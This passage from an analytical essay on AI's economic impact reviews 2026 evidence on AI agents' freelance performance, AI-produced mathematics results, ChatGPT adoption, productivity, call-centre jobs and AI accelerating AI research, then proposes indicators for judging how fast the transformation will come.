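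What engineers try to build matters too. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that replacing workers is only one direction AI could take, and that researchers neglect systems designed to make people and teams more capable. If AI mostly complemented workers, the number of people would still limit output, and growth might speed up without exploding.

Human nature matters most in the last row of the table. Growiec and Prettner ask what a planner who cared only about human welfare would do if AI able to do all work might also cause human extinction. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would spend heavily to reduce the danger, and might choose not to develop such AI if some danger remained. This is because people value each increase in wealth less as they get richer, a trait that also appears in Hanson's formula. Even enormous prosperity may therefore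 not justify a small chance of extinction.

This gives the sceptic a better argument than the claim that people never change. People may fear catastrophe enough to stop a transformation that the technology allows. But unlike a planner who decides for everyone, real companies and governments decide separately, and each may expect the others to go ahead. Whether ordinary caution can slow AI therefore depends on whether people can build institutions that act on it. Their ability to do so has varied a great deal over the centuries, while human nature has stayed much the same.

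## What the effects of AI so far show

In the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI has improved abruptly at some kinds of work and more than a billion people have started to use it, but its measurable effects on output and employment are still small. Both sides can therefore point to recent evidence.

### Freelance projects and mathematical problems

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, real projects that freelancers completed for pay. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus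 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is a very fast change, but the index is too new to have an earlier trend, so the trend test does not apply. The index also leaves out much of what employees do, such as working out what a client really wants.

A success rate of 41 percent may still matter a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $100. A client who tries the agent first pays $120, plus $600 if the agent fails. At a 2.5 percent success rate, this costs $705 on average, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, it costs $472. A technology can improve for years without being worth using, then become worthwhile within months.

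Mathematics has a long enough record to show a sudden change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year, so the rate rose about seventyfold or more. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

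Many of the other results came from OpenAI, which released 372 in one day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception.

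Many mathematicians had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens described one of the results as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. These reactions come from people who chose to write in, but they suggest that even specialists found the change hard to foresee.

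The count measures fame, which is a poor guide to usefulness. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find some. Mathematics is also unusually easy to transform, because a proof needs no factory, customers or permits, and a computer can often check it. The break shows that machines can transform a field within months while the people in it keep the same dispositions, but it is much weaker evidence that the same could happen in hospitals or on building sites.

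### How quickly people took it up

OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion for September 2026, or about one person in seven. Earlier technologies generally spread more slowly:

| Technology | Spread | Time taken |
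|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American homes | from 8% to 68% of homes | 23 years (1907–1930) |
| World Wide Web | from public release to about 1 billion internet users | 14 years (1991–2005) |
| Facebook | from launch to 1 billion monthly users | under 9 years (2004–2012) |
| ChatGPT | from launch to 1.2 billion weekly users | under 4 years (2022–2026) |

The comparison with electricity makes ChatGPT's spread look more impressive than it was. Electricians had to wire each house, whereas most of ChatGPT's users already had a phone and an internet connection and could try it for free. Its number of users nearly tripled each year up to October 2025, but grew by only about 50 percent in the following year.

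Even so, these numbers count against the idea that human dispositions will delay the use of new machines for generations. Pinker predicted that engineers would fit computers to people, and a program that answers ordinary questions in ordinary language fits them very well.

But the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use AI. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they distinguish between giving people a tool and changing how those people work.

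### Young people and AI companions

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries is the most direct evidence on whether AI changes what people want. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

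If only 7 percent lacked a close human friend, at least 26 of the 33 percent who had used an AI companion must have had one. That is at least three-quarters of these users, so for most of them AI had not replaced all human friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. It also can't show whether friendships have weakened, because it has no comparable figures from before chatbots.

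Humphrey's Romans would recognise the wish for a confidant who listens and doesn't gossip, but they would not recognise an AI confidant. A third of the young people surveyed had taken up this new kind of companionship, most of them presumably within the past four years, because of very old needs. The survey therefore supports the sceptic's first premise, that human nature stays the same, and counts against the second.

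### Output and productivity

AI's largest economic effect so far comes from the money companies spend on it. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that American investment in data centres and their power supply will average about 3.6 percent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took during their booms.

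Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom had raised output so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count as American output. The boom had therefore raised output by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

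Furman's estimates cover spending by companies and shareholders but leave out what AI helps people produce. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of chatbots. Higher prices are easier to see. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a publication of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that demand from AI companies has raised the cost of memory chips and that consumers are starting to pay more for electronics.

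Some economists are more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the economy is reaching the rising part of a "J-curve", in which firms' measured productivity first falls while they spend time and money learning to use a new technology, then rises. In a July interview in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman said that most firms had not really started, some had hired people to work out how to use AI but had seen no gains yet, and perhaps a tenth had learned to use it well and were much more productive. But the economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in the same article, calculated that in 2026 the United States was producing less than before from the same equipment and workers.

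Even Furman's optimistic forecast is modest. He expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, so that output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. Over a lifetime that would make people much richer. But according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), output per hour in the United States grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007, so the growth Furman expects would be only slightly faster than it was then.

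Technology companies are betting on much larger effects. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They calculate that the investment is consistent with a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is evidence of what the companies expect, which could be wrong.

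But early economic figures are a poor guide to a technology's eventual importance. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. An information technology boom was already raising American productivity at the time.

### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look first for signs that AI is about to replace large numbers of workers, since much of their work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment data, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots.

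After more than a decade of growth, employment is clearly shrinking, but slowly. If it kept shrinking at the same average rate, it would take about 35 years to halve. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, a loss that doesn't show up in unemployment figures.

Timing alone does not show how much of the decline AI caused, because firms may also have cut staff for other reasons or moved customers to websites. The global figure also does not describe every country. The Straits Times, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026), cites an industry estimate that contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

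### Is AI speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion would probably appear in AI research before it appeared in national output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic holding interviews and examining internal data.

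METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate from a combined index of test scores was 1.9 times the old rate, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

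To double the pace of progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each has contributed 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total to 4 requires 3 units from methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

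Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up was about 4 to 9 times at first, and is perhaps 10 times now that the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's own index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the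 laboratory's recent gains.

Both of Google's statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of research just to keep progress at its old rate. Google may also have got more out of AI since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely.

METR's estimate changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI systems doing research without humans would be worth more to a company than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance before 2029, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the group's forecasts had barely moved. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately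 slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be about 1.24-fold. Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several other methods, and most gave 2027 as well, but these methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on reports from Anthropic, so they are far from independent.

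The abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What would tell the two sides apart

Narayanan and Kapoor predict fast progress in ability with little economic effect, because organisations adapt slowly. An economy shortly before explosive growth would look the same. Suppose AI does work worth 0.1 percent of national output, and the amount doubles every year. After three years it is worth 0.8 percent, which is hard to find in the statistics. After nine years it is worth about half of today's output. If the doubling stopped after five years, at 3.2 percent, the figures for the first three years would be the same.

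The small effects of 2026 should therefore move a forecaster only a little. Someone might think that such small effects had a 95 percent chance if AI will spread over decades, and an 80 percent chance if it will transform the economy within ten years. If they began with even odds between these two views, they should now give the fast one about 46 percent. (These probabilities are also invented.)

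Later observations could be much more informative:

| What to watch | If AI spreads over decades | If a sudden transformation is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Falls back as easy gains run out | Keeps rising, at several companies |
| Use by firms | Help with separate tasks | Whole projects and departments run by AI |
| Growth in output per hour | Stays near 1.5 to 2.5% a year | Rises well above 3% and keeps rising |
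| Slow steps, such as drug trials and building power stations | Take about as long as now | Become much shorter |

The pace of research should give the earliest evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If that is right, other companies should soon see their progress speed up as Anthropic has, and the acceleration should grow. If progress at Anthropic has returned to its old rate by the end of 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, the case for an early intelligence explosion will be much weaker.

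Faster research would not settle whether AI will transform the economy, since a laboratory could have superhuman AI researchers while hospitals and builders worked much as before. The steps in the last row of the table are the best test of wider change, because they depend on regulators, patients and physical construction as well as on intelligence. If governments or companies chose to stop, a decade with little change would be weak evidence of what AI could have done.
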